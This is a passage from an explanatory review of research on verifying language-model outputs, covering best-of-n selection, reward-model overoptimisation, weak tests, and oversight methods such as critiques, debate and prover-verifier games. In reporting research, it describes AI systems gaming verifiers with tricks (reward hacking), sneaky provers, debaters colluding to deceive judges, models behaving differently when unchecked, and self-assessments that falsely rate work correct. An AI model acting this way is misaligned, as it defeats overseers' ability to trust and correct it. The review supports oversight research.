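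The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. For a time, they judged it fairly reliably but almost never gave it as an answer. With more training, production caught up with verification in most models. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off.

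Verification was less reliable when a fact changed. After training on sentences with a new cure, the models named only the new cure but still confirmed both the old and new cures as correct. The new sentences never said that the old cure was wrong, and news about real events often leaves out such corrections too.

#### The same gap in frontier models

Davidson and colleagues also tested two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3, which newer models have since overtaken. They asked the models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could often verify facts that they couldn't produce, especially facts about less widely reported events. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

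An 80% TPR and a 12% FPR give a ratio of 6.7. If half the candidates were right, filtering with these rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. Song and colleagues found almost no gain on facts, but they had each model judge its own answers, so it might well believe the wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, and a model can reject one of those because it is unfamiliar to it.

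Another of their tests shows that how well a model rejects wrong answers depends on which wrong answers it is given. They asked whether a song had held a given place in the American singles chart in a given week. Both models rejected a random other song from the top ten more reliably than the song that had held the same place a week earlier or later. A generator with partial knowledge of the chart may well offer the song from the wrong week.

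The 87% is therefore a calculation for wrong answers like those in the test, and GPT 5.4 might accept its own wrong answers more often. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-n, so the experiment doesn't show how much a frontier model could gain by checking its own factual answers. More reasoning made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements, and it didn't close the gap between producing and verifying answers.

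## Experiments that raise the number of candidates

Pairing different models shows how well a verifier judges typical candidates, but best-of-n with a large n depends on the few candidates with the highest scores, which a small test rarely reaches. To study these, researchers keep the generator and verifier fixed, raise n, and compare the verifier's choice with a measure of quality they trust more, such as an answer key, a longer set of tests or a larger reward model. In an early example, Cobbe and colleagues found that their verifier's choices got worse beyond about 400 candidates. In most of these experiments, a verifier "matches" its generator if the two are about the same size.

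Researchers don't have to run best-of-n separately for every n. They draw one large pool of N candidates and rank it from the lowest verifier score to the highest. The candidate at rank i wins a random batch of n with probability

(i − 1 choose n − 1) / (N choose n),

because the other n − 1 members of the batch must all come from the i − 1 candidates below it. Weighting each candidate's trusted score by this probability gives the average result of best-of-n.

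### Coverage grows faster than selection improves

Brown and colleagues found that making 10,000 attempts per problem greatly increased coverage, even for weak models. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57%. More attempts did not help the Pythia models on CodeContests, where none of them solved a single problem.

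For most models and tasks, coverage roughly followed the formula

coverage ≈ exp(a·n^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in n divides the logarithm of coverage by the same factor. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage was 82.9% with 100 candidates and 98.4% with 10,000. A curve through these two points has a factor of about 3.5 and gives 94.7% for 1,000 candidates.

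Over the same range, the best result from choosing an answer by majority vote or with the reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The reward model had 8 billion parameters, as many as the generator, so matching the generator's size was not enough.

The reward model might have failed because the correct answers were lucky guesses, with no valid reasoning for it to detect. To test this, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers to GSM8K problems and found more than 90% of it valid. A better verifier could therefore have used the reasoning to help identify correct answers. They did not check Pythia-160M's reasoning, so guessing may account for some of its 57%.

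When tests or a proof checker can select the answer, higher coverage leads directly to more solved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved more issues than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% against 26.7%), at about a fifth of the price. But these results relied on the benchmark's own tests to select the answer, and a programmer with a new bug usually has no such tests.

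### Programs that pass the tests but are wrong

Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of simple programming problems, as the verifier. Their trusted measure was the much longer set of tests in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. One problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early code model, wrote a function that also rounded each number down to a whole number. This function passed the original tests, which contain only whole numbers, but failed an extended test with 0.5 in the list. Other wrong programs couldn't handle an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

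The weaker the generator, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Even after filtering, many weak models were right less often than GPT-4o was on its first attempt, so no amount of sampling could have made them as accurate.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the problems less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass. Iyengar's figures for HumanEval suggest a simpler reason. Only 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs pass the tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's, but Vicuna-7B writes far more wrong programs. If 10% of Vicuna-7B's programs and 90% of GPT-4o's are correct, and every correct program passes, then about 12% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

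#### When another attempt does more harm than good

Stroebl and colleagues also measured the effect of penalizing wrong programs. Each model wrote 200 programs per HumanEval problem. For each limit K on the number of attempts, they took the first program that passed the ordinary tests. The score, on the same scale as before, was 1 if that program was correct, −c if it was wrong and 0 if no program passed. They repeated this with the programs in 1,000 random orders.

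With c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. With a high enough c, it was zero, so the user would do better not to use the model at all. Including the price of computing would lower these limits further.

The earlier example, where half the problems are easy (p = 0.5) and half are hard (p = 0.01), shows how the best limit can be so low. The table uses the same verifier and c = 4, so an accepted answer is worth having only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct.

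| Attempt | Correct among answers accepted on this attempt | Average reward if the user stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 0.081 |
| 2 | 80.4% | 0.083 |
| 3 | 72% | 0.048 |
| 4 | 62% | −0.006 |
| 10 | 19% | −0.36 |

The best limit is two attempts, because by the third too many of the remaining problems are hard ones.

The best limit varied between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with more attempts. It rose slowly for the Code Llama models, so many more attempts were worthwhile when c was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

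### A large reward model in place of human judges

Summaries and advice have no tests, and having people rate tens of thousands of candidates costs too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model:

1. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the truth.
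2. A generator wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these comparisons, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the gold score of the answer it chose.

As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve

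gold score = d(α − βd)

fitted the results well. The score is 0 for the generator's average answer, α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. The peak is at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. This is a divergence of 4, which best-of-n reaches at about 150 candidates. The gain would be gone at d = 4, or about 24 million candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

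Gao and colleagues considered several ways a proxy can go wrong. If its score is the true quality plus independent random noise, selection partly favors high noise. When quality and noise follow bell curves with equal variance, only half of any rise in the proxy score comes from higher quality. But noise of this kind never makes the true quality fall. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

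#### Reward-model size and training data

Larger reward models reached higher gold scores and had a smaller β, so they withstood more selection. Both α and β changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the amount of training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used newer models to look for one. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the generator had 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 new prompts.

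The gain at the best n grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the gains, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A formula based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Under either formula, each additional comparison adds less than the one before.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit from a simplified model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence and q is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain is at most

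σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2qM))).

The data therefore limit how much selection is worth doing. If qM = 1,000, the limit stops rising at K = 7.6, which best-of-n reaches at about 5,400 candidates. Beyond that point, adding comparisons can still raise the limit.

### Larger generators with the same reward model

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a larger generator needs a larger verifier. They kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and increased the generator from 1.2 billion to 6 billion. If the larger generator exploited the reward model's errors more, its gold score should have peaked at a smaller n or fallen further below the proxy score.

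The larger generator started with better answers and gained less from selection, but the gold scores for both generators peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A reward model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. The 12-million-parameter reward model improved the larger generator's answers even though it was 500 times smaller.

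This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers miss far more of a strong generator's errors. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues had answer keys, while Gao and colleagues relied on a gold model no larger than their larger generator. An error that both the proxy and the gold model miss does not widen the gap between their scores. Gao and colleagues also compared only two generators, both from the GPT-3 family. Their experiment is evidence that a larger generator need not overoptimise a reward model sooner, but weak evidence that its errors are as easy to detect as a smaller generator's.

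### Errors in the trusted measure

Every trusted measure in these experiments is also a verifier and can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found a GSM8K problem with a wrong answer in the key. It was the only problem in their sample for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never produced the key's answer in 10,000 attempts, so the coverage figures counted an error in the key as a failure of the generator.

The extended programming tests have similar weaknesses. Stroebl and colleagues assume that every program that passes them is correct, and note that if some are not, even more of the accepted programs are wrong. The extended tests may also reject some reasonable programs. For example, certain problems don't specify what to do with an empty list, and the tests reject a program that reports an error, though that may be as reasonable as returning an empty list. Without the extended tests, nobody would have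 seen the gap, because every program that passed the ordinary tests would have counted as correct.

An experiment with a gold reward model measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model's preferences, but not how far those preferences depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human ratings to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also warn that reward models' errors are correlated. Selection may therefore favour answers that both the proxy and the gold model overrate, which would raise the gold score while the answers get worse. True quality could start to fall at a lower number of candidates than these experiments suggest.

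### Ways to limit overoptimisation

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare overoptimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They look for the "hacking threshold", the amount of selection beyond which true quality falls, and study three ways to stay near it:

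- Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). Setting λ to 0 ignores the scores, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 5, a candidate with a score of 0.9 wins 2.7 times as often as one with a score of 0.7.
- Best-of-Poisson runs best-of-n with a random n, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. With a single setting to adjust, it comes very close to the highest average score possible for a given KL divergence.
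- HedgeTune is a program that chooses the setting for either method, or the n for ordinary best-of-n. It uses a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores to find the point where more selection stops raising true quality.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only on the 5% of answers it scored highest. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on the preferences of a larger reward model, reversing a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between people. A well-chosen setting kept the true score at its peak in cases where it rose and then fell. If a proxy's scores disagreed with the true scores throughout, ignoring the proxy worked best.

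HedgeTune relies on a theorem that, as n grows, average true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem too generally, for any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose that outputs are good if their proxy scores fall between the generator's 50th and 90th percentiles or in its top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then picks a good output 61% of the time at n = 3, about 5% at n = 45 and nearly always at n = 10,000. The theorem holds if true quality rises and then falls at most once as the proxy score increases. Without that assumption, checking a wide range of n is safer than stopping at the first peak.

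In experiments by Huang and colleagues, best-of-n also got worse as n grew, while their InferenceTimePessimism method did not. All these methods limit the damage from a reward model's errors without correcting the errors. Tuning the methods requires some trusted scores, which may be hard to get for the tasks where a user most needs a verifier.

### Varying the verifier's strength

A generator can also improve without a better verifier for the problem at hand. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Test-Time Self-Play*, using recent programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. They kept the problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once but in fewer than 70% of 512 attempts. A verifier's strength here means the share of wrong programs it rejects, regardless of the verifier's size. Four artificial verifiers rejected 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs,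 and three others used the benchmark's public tests, its private tests or both. The combined tests also served as the trusted measure of correctness.

More candidates helped rejection sampling mainly when the verifier was strong, as Bayes' rule predicts. If 10% of programs are correct, and the verifier accepts all the correct ones and rejects 75% of the wrong ones, only 31% of the accepted programs are correct.

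Yoshiyama and colleagues' alternative, Test-Time Self-Play, trains the generator on practice problems related to the target:

1. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a short program and a problem that the program solves. Running the program on test inputs gives the correct outputs.
2. Another copy, the solver, tries to solve the problem and earns a reward if its program passes all the tests.
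3. The proposer earns the most when the solver succeeds about half the time, which keeps the problems neither too easy nor too hard.
4. After many rounds, the solver attempts the target problem.

Across all problems and at every verifier strength, this method beat rejection sampling, majority voting and a method that improves the prompt. Its lead was largest with weak verifiers. With no verifier for the target, it raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points. But it gained almost nothing on problems that the original model solved at most 10% of the time. With the strongest verifiers, it did slightly worse on these problems than sampling from the original model, because those verifiers could pick out the original model's rare correct programs.

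The paper's subtitle, "Scaling without a Verifier", applies only to the target problem. Training still depends on accurate tests for the practice problems. These tests are easy to obtain because the proposer starts from a program and builds the problem around it. The method also requires a separate round of training for every target, so it suits only problems worth that effort.

### Training a generator against a verifier

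Sampling more candidates leaves the generator unchanged, whereas training on the verifier's verdicts changes the generator's later outputs, so it learns which errors the verifier accepts.

In a hypothetical example, 20% of a generator's outputs are correct, 0.1% use a trick that always fools the verifier, and 79.9% contain other errors. The verifier accepts 80% of the correct outputs, all of the tricks and 10% of the other errors. A user who picks at random among the accepted outputs gets a correct one 66% of the time and a trick 0.4% of the time. Drawing more candidates does not change these rates. Now suppose each round of training makes the generator's new outputs resemble the ones the verifier just accepted.

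| Rounds of training | Correct outputs | Tricks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 66% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 96% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 70% | 30% |
| 30 | 20% | 80% |

At first, training removes ordinary errors and does far better than sampling. The trick then displaces correct outputs, because the verifier accepts it slightly more often and the advantage compounds. Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed in this way, learning to give nearly the same answer to every question. Stroebl and colleagues also warn that a model trained on feedback from an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

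Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the generator to earn higher proxy scores. The gold score again rose and fell, but along a different curve:

gold score = d(α − β·log d).

Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further from its starting point than sampling did for the same gain. But at equal proxy scores, the two methods gave similar gold scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Training was therefore no worse than sampling if it stopped in time. Penalizing KL divergence, a common safeguard, had only the effect of stopping earlier. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that other training settings might change this.

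Training can overoptimise even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The same curve fitted the win rates judged by GPT-4 well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimisation.

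Another safeguard is to retrain the verifier on the generator's latest outputs, so that it encounters the tricks the generator has learned. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit by dividing a total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. Every stage contributes (d/k)(α − β·log(d/k)), so the total is

d(α − β·log d + β·log k).

Retraining therefore adds β·d·log k to the gold score without enlarging the reward model. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it experimentally.

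## Experiments that give a weaker verifier help

Retraining a verifier on a generator's latest outputs can help it keep up with the generator. Researchers have also combined several verifiers, given a verifier more time to reason, checked its objections, shown it critiques or debates, and trained the generator to write answers that are easier to check. The "weaker" verifier in these experiments is usually smaller than the generator or worse at solving the task. Help can add ability, so that the verifier reasons better about the same facts, or information, meaning facts about the case that it did not have.

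### Combining weak verifiers

A group of weak verifiers can select good answers if the user knows how much to trust each one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) built a system called Weaver to estimate this. They collected 33 open reward models and LLM judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters each. The generator, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

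Some verifiers chose a right answer up to 37.5 percentage points more often than others. Averaging the scores of ten leading reward models gave a right answer 69.1% of the time, barely better than taking the generator's first answer (68.4%) and worse than a majority vote (72.2%).

With thousands of labelled answers, a user could measure each verifier's reliability directly. Weaver needs labels for only a few questions and infers the rest from how often the verifiers agree:

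1. Rescale every verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, because some verifiers give probabilities and others give numbers on scales of their own.
2. Turn each score into "accept" or "reject", using the labelled questions to choose the cut-off.
3. Drop verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, for example, drop any verifier that accepts less than 20% or more than 80% of them.
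4. Estimate the TPR and FPR of each remaining verifier from its agreement with the others.
5. Use Bayes' rule to turn the verdicts on each answer into a probability that it is correct, and choose the answer with the highest probability.

#### How agreement reveals reliability

Two verifiers that can both recognise correct answers will accept the same answers more often than chance predicts. If their mistakes are independent and a share p of the answers is correct, the excess over chance is

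p(1 − p) × (TPR − FPR of one verifier) × (TPR − FPR of the other).

Suppose half the answers are correct, and verifiers A, B and C accept 60%, 60% and 55% of them. By chance, A and B would both accept 36% of the answers, but they actually both accept 42%, an excess of 6 points. The excess is 1.5 points for A and C and 1 point for B and C. These three figures have only one solution in which the verifiers are better than chance, and together with the acceptance rates they give both error rates:

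| Verifier | TPR − FPR | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 90% | 30% |
| B | 0.4 | 80% | 40% |
| C | 0.1 | 60% | 50% |

Now suppose that A accepts the first of two answers and rejects the second, while B and C do the opposite. A simple vote picks the second answer. Bayes' rule gives the first a 44% chance of being correct and the second only 26%, because A is much more reliable than B or C.

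The same agreement figures would fit three verifiers that are all worse than chance, so Weaver must assume that most of its verifiers are better than chance. It also assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently, but verifiers that share a misconception agree on wrong answers, which makes them look more reliable than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added verifier helped less than the one before, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

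#### Results with large and small models

| Generator | Verifiers | Majority vote | Weaver | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Up to 72B | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 8B | 57.2% | 70.0% | 97.4% |

With the larger models, Weaver closed nearly four fifths of the gap between majority voting and a perfect verifier. Its accuracy was slightly above the 86.7% that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, reached with one answer per question. With the smaller models, Weaver closed only about a third of the gap. The 8B generator's higher coverage does not mean it is more capable, because most of the questions are multiple choice and a model whose guesses vary will eventually pick the right option.

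A user with few labels might not reach 87.7%. In one of the paper's tests, Weaver scored 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%, although another test shows no difference between 1% and 5%. The best single rule for dropping verifiers averaged 85.2%, and no rule was best on all four benchmarks.

Running more than 30 verifiers on every answer also takes a lot of compute. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probability from the question and answer alone. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by 99.97%. Total compute fell by about 97%, because the generator still had to write 100 answers. This verifier is about 175 times smaller than the generator, but it was trained and tested on questions from the same benchmark, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

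Weaver adds ability by combining what many models learned in training. Its verifiers get no information about a question that the generator doesn't also get.

### More time to reason

A conventional reward model scores a solution immediately after reading it. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write out a check of the solution before answering "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes". A single written check can contain mistakes, so the verifier writes 32 and averages their scores.

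In one example, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for buying both. The candidate solution overlooks the word "each" and calculates a price of $8 for the pair. A conventional reward model scored this solution 0.999, while the generative verifier calculated the correct price of $16 and scored the solution 0.0015.

Gemini 1.0 Pro, a 2023 Google model, generated the solutions and solved 73% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems with one attempt each. Best-of-n with a 9-billion-parameter generative verifier raised this to 93.4%. Generative verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters all selected solutions better than Gemini 1.0 Pro as an LLM judge, even though Gemini was more capable and wrote 32 checks per solution. Training a model to verify can therefore make up for lower general ability.

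Writing out its reasoning also helped the verifier. The same kind of verifier was only as good as a conventional reward model, or slightly better, when it skipped this step. A verifier that wrote out its reasoning and was trained only on school problems raised accuracy on the harder MATH problems from 28% to 44.6% with 32 candidates. With only about five candidates, it matched a conventional reward model that had 32. Its lead over the conventional model was small on college mathematics, at 56.1% against 53.0%.

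A generative verifier adds ability when it is in use without seeing a reference solution, but its training relied on reference solutions. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write the example checks for training, and showed it a reference solution that reached the right answer. They then kept only the checks with the right verdict. This filter isn't enough without the reference, because a check with bad reasoning still has an even chance of ending in the right verdict.

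A verifier with fewer parameters than its generator may still use more compute. Checking each of 32 candidates 32 times takes 1,024 checks per problem. Longer reasoning also has limits. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, reasoning models still had trouble with hard problems and strong generators.

### Checking the verifier's objections

A mathematical proof written in ordinary language has no final answer that a program can check against a key. A verifier has to find flaws in the reasoning, and it can learn to report flaws that don't exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in training a proof-writing model at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

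Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs: 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor errors, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier had to list a proof's problems and then predict its score, and it earned more reward the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score. If a proof deserved 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by predicting 0 and describing an error that did not exist.

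Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems the verifier reported were real and justified its score. They trained the meta-verifier on a sample of the verifier's reports that mathematicians had rated. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, which lowered the reward for reports that contained invented problems. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its predicted scores were no more accurate than before.

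The meta-verifier produced the quality figures, so part of the rise may come from reports that it rates highly but that aren't actually better. Because the scores didn't become more accurate, this test is not evidence that the verifier would choose better among finished proofs. Real objections are still useful when the generator uses them to revise a proof.

#### Labelling proofs without mathematicians

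As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes many independent reports on a proof.
2. For each report that claims a problem, the meta-verifier makes several assessments, and the report counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough valid reports give the proof the lowest score that any report assigned, that score becomes its label.
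4. If no report contains a confirmed problem, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to a mathematician or out of the data.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling, and Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' in spot checks. The procedure relies on Christiano and Leike's argument about software bugs, that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. Writing many reports makes it more likely that at least one identifies the flaw, and the meta-verifier then only has to confirm it.

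#### One model in both roles

An early version of the generator tended to label its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues corrected this by making about a quarter of the generator's reward depend on how honestly and accurately it assessed its own proof. For the hardest problems, they then used this model as both generator and verifier. It wrote 64 proofs, checked each of them 64 times, and revised the best ones to address the problems it had identified. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds.

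Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. A verifier equal to its generator in size, ability and information can therefore be very useful if it is trained for the role and given many times more compute. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models without such training gained little from checking their own work.

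Requiring a proof to pass 64 checks in a row works only if the verifier rarely reports flaws that don't exist. Suppose each check detects a certain flaw 10% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is about 0.1%. But if each check also has a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw, a perfect proof passes all 64 only 4% of the time. That false report rate would have to be about 1% for a perfect proof to have an even chance of passing. Repeating the check also doesn't help with a flaw that the model can never detect.

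### Critiques for human judges

A model can also show its objections to a person, who decides whether they are right. This is hard to test, because tasks that people can't judge unaided usually have no known answer. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike recommends a randomised trial:

1. Take a real question and an AI system's answer to it.
2. Make a copy of the answer with a subtle flaw in it.
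3. Show each judge either the original or the copy, with or without AI help.
4. Compare how often judges with and without help find the flaw.

A listener objected that judges might notice someone had altered the text but not recognise the flaw. Leike added that an AI assistant might be especially good at spotting text that another AI system had deliberately spoiled, which would make the assistant look more useful than it is.

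*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues, 2022), which Leike co-wrote, tested whether critiques by a model help people find flaws in summaries. The summaries were written by a model, by people, or by people who had deliberately hidden an error in them. People found more flaws in all three kinds when they could read the critiques. Leike described the effect as still fairly subtle and accepted that the planted errors may have been easy to find.

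Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models write good answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and explain what is wrong with bad ones. Their results suggested that even large models may detect flaws that they don't describe.

In OpenAI's CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained models to criticise code. These critics also sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which can mislead a reviewer into rejecting good code. People working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone.

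When there are many candidates, reporting a bug that doesn't exist usually does less harm than missing a real one, because a reviewer who wrongly rejects a program can look at another. False reports do more harm when correct programs are very rare, or when a programmer changes working code in response.

A critique mostly improves the reviewer's ability to find flaws, by pointing out ones the reviewer would otherwise have to search the text for. If the critic has run the program and reports what happened, the critique also gives the reviewer new information.

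A person can also question an assistant instead of reading a finished critique. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an unreliable language model while they worked on difficult tasks. They did substantially better than both the model alone and people without it, so they must have rejected some of its bad advice, even though it could provide information they lacked. "Scalable oversight" refers to attempts to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors.

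Leike would like to repeat the process, with each trusted assistant helping people evaluate a more capable one. He considers it an open problem to know when people can trust an assistant whose work they can't evaluate directly. A capable model might detect which tasks its supervisors can't check and behave differently on those.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge reads the arguments and chooses an answer. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half.

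Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, summarise the early results on debate. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people did not help human judges with little time. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) trained debaters only to be persuasive, without telling them which answers were true, and their debates helped both people and weaker models judge.

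Most of this work used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts such as short stories. The debaters could read the text but the judge could not. Much of the evidence in the debates was quotations that the experimenters' system had confirmed were in the text. Debate therefore gave the judge information about the text, selected by two opponents who each looked for passages that helped their side. A judge who had read the whole text would have had less to gain from the debate.

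In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks on which the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. On these tasks, the advantage of debate over letting the judge answer alone shrank or disappeared. So although the successes on QuALITY are good evidence that debate can convey facts to a judge, they are poor evidence that it can make up for a judge's lack of ability.

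Stronger models still tend to judge debates better. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) paired debaters and judges of varying strength in three-round debates. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' results to change little because one debater's gain is the other's loss. The results were similar on QuALITY and a set of logic puzzles, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stronger judges did hardly any better.

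These experiments also assume that the debaters really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. Some positions may also be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true. A debater can make an obfuscated argument, one so long and complicated that the opponent can't find the flaw in it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites recent theoretical work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on when debate stays reliable despite such arguments. The paper itself proposes supplementing debate with a procedure that has statistical guarantees and makes an AI agent act more cautiously while it works.

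### Training generators to write checkable answers

A prover–verifier game trains a strong generator (the prover) to write solutions that a much smaller verifier can check. The idea comes from interactive proofs. The methods above change how the generator writes only incidentally, if at all.

Kirchner and colleagues first showed why a weaker verifier might need help. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, went through each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

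The game has several rounds, each with two stages:

1. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover in two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

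The prover started each round from the same original model, while the verifier's training data included more of the sneaky prover's tricks each time. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions, and its errors became subtler. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while a later one might contain a single mistake in turning words into an equation.

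The verifier also got better at picking correct solutions from a batch in which exactly half were correct. Because that share was fixed, the improvement can't have come only from the helpful prover writing more correct solutions.

#### What people gained

The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate over the rounds, and people judged them faster and more accurately, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgments. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often, but still less often than those of the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model might avoid it by first solving the problem in its own way and then writing a separate explanation.

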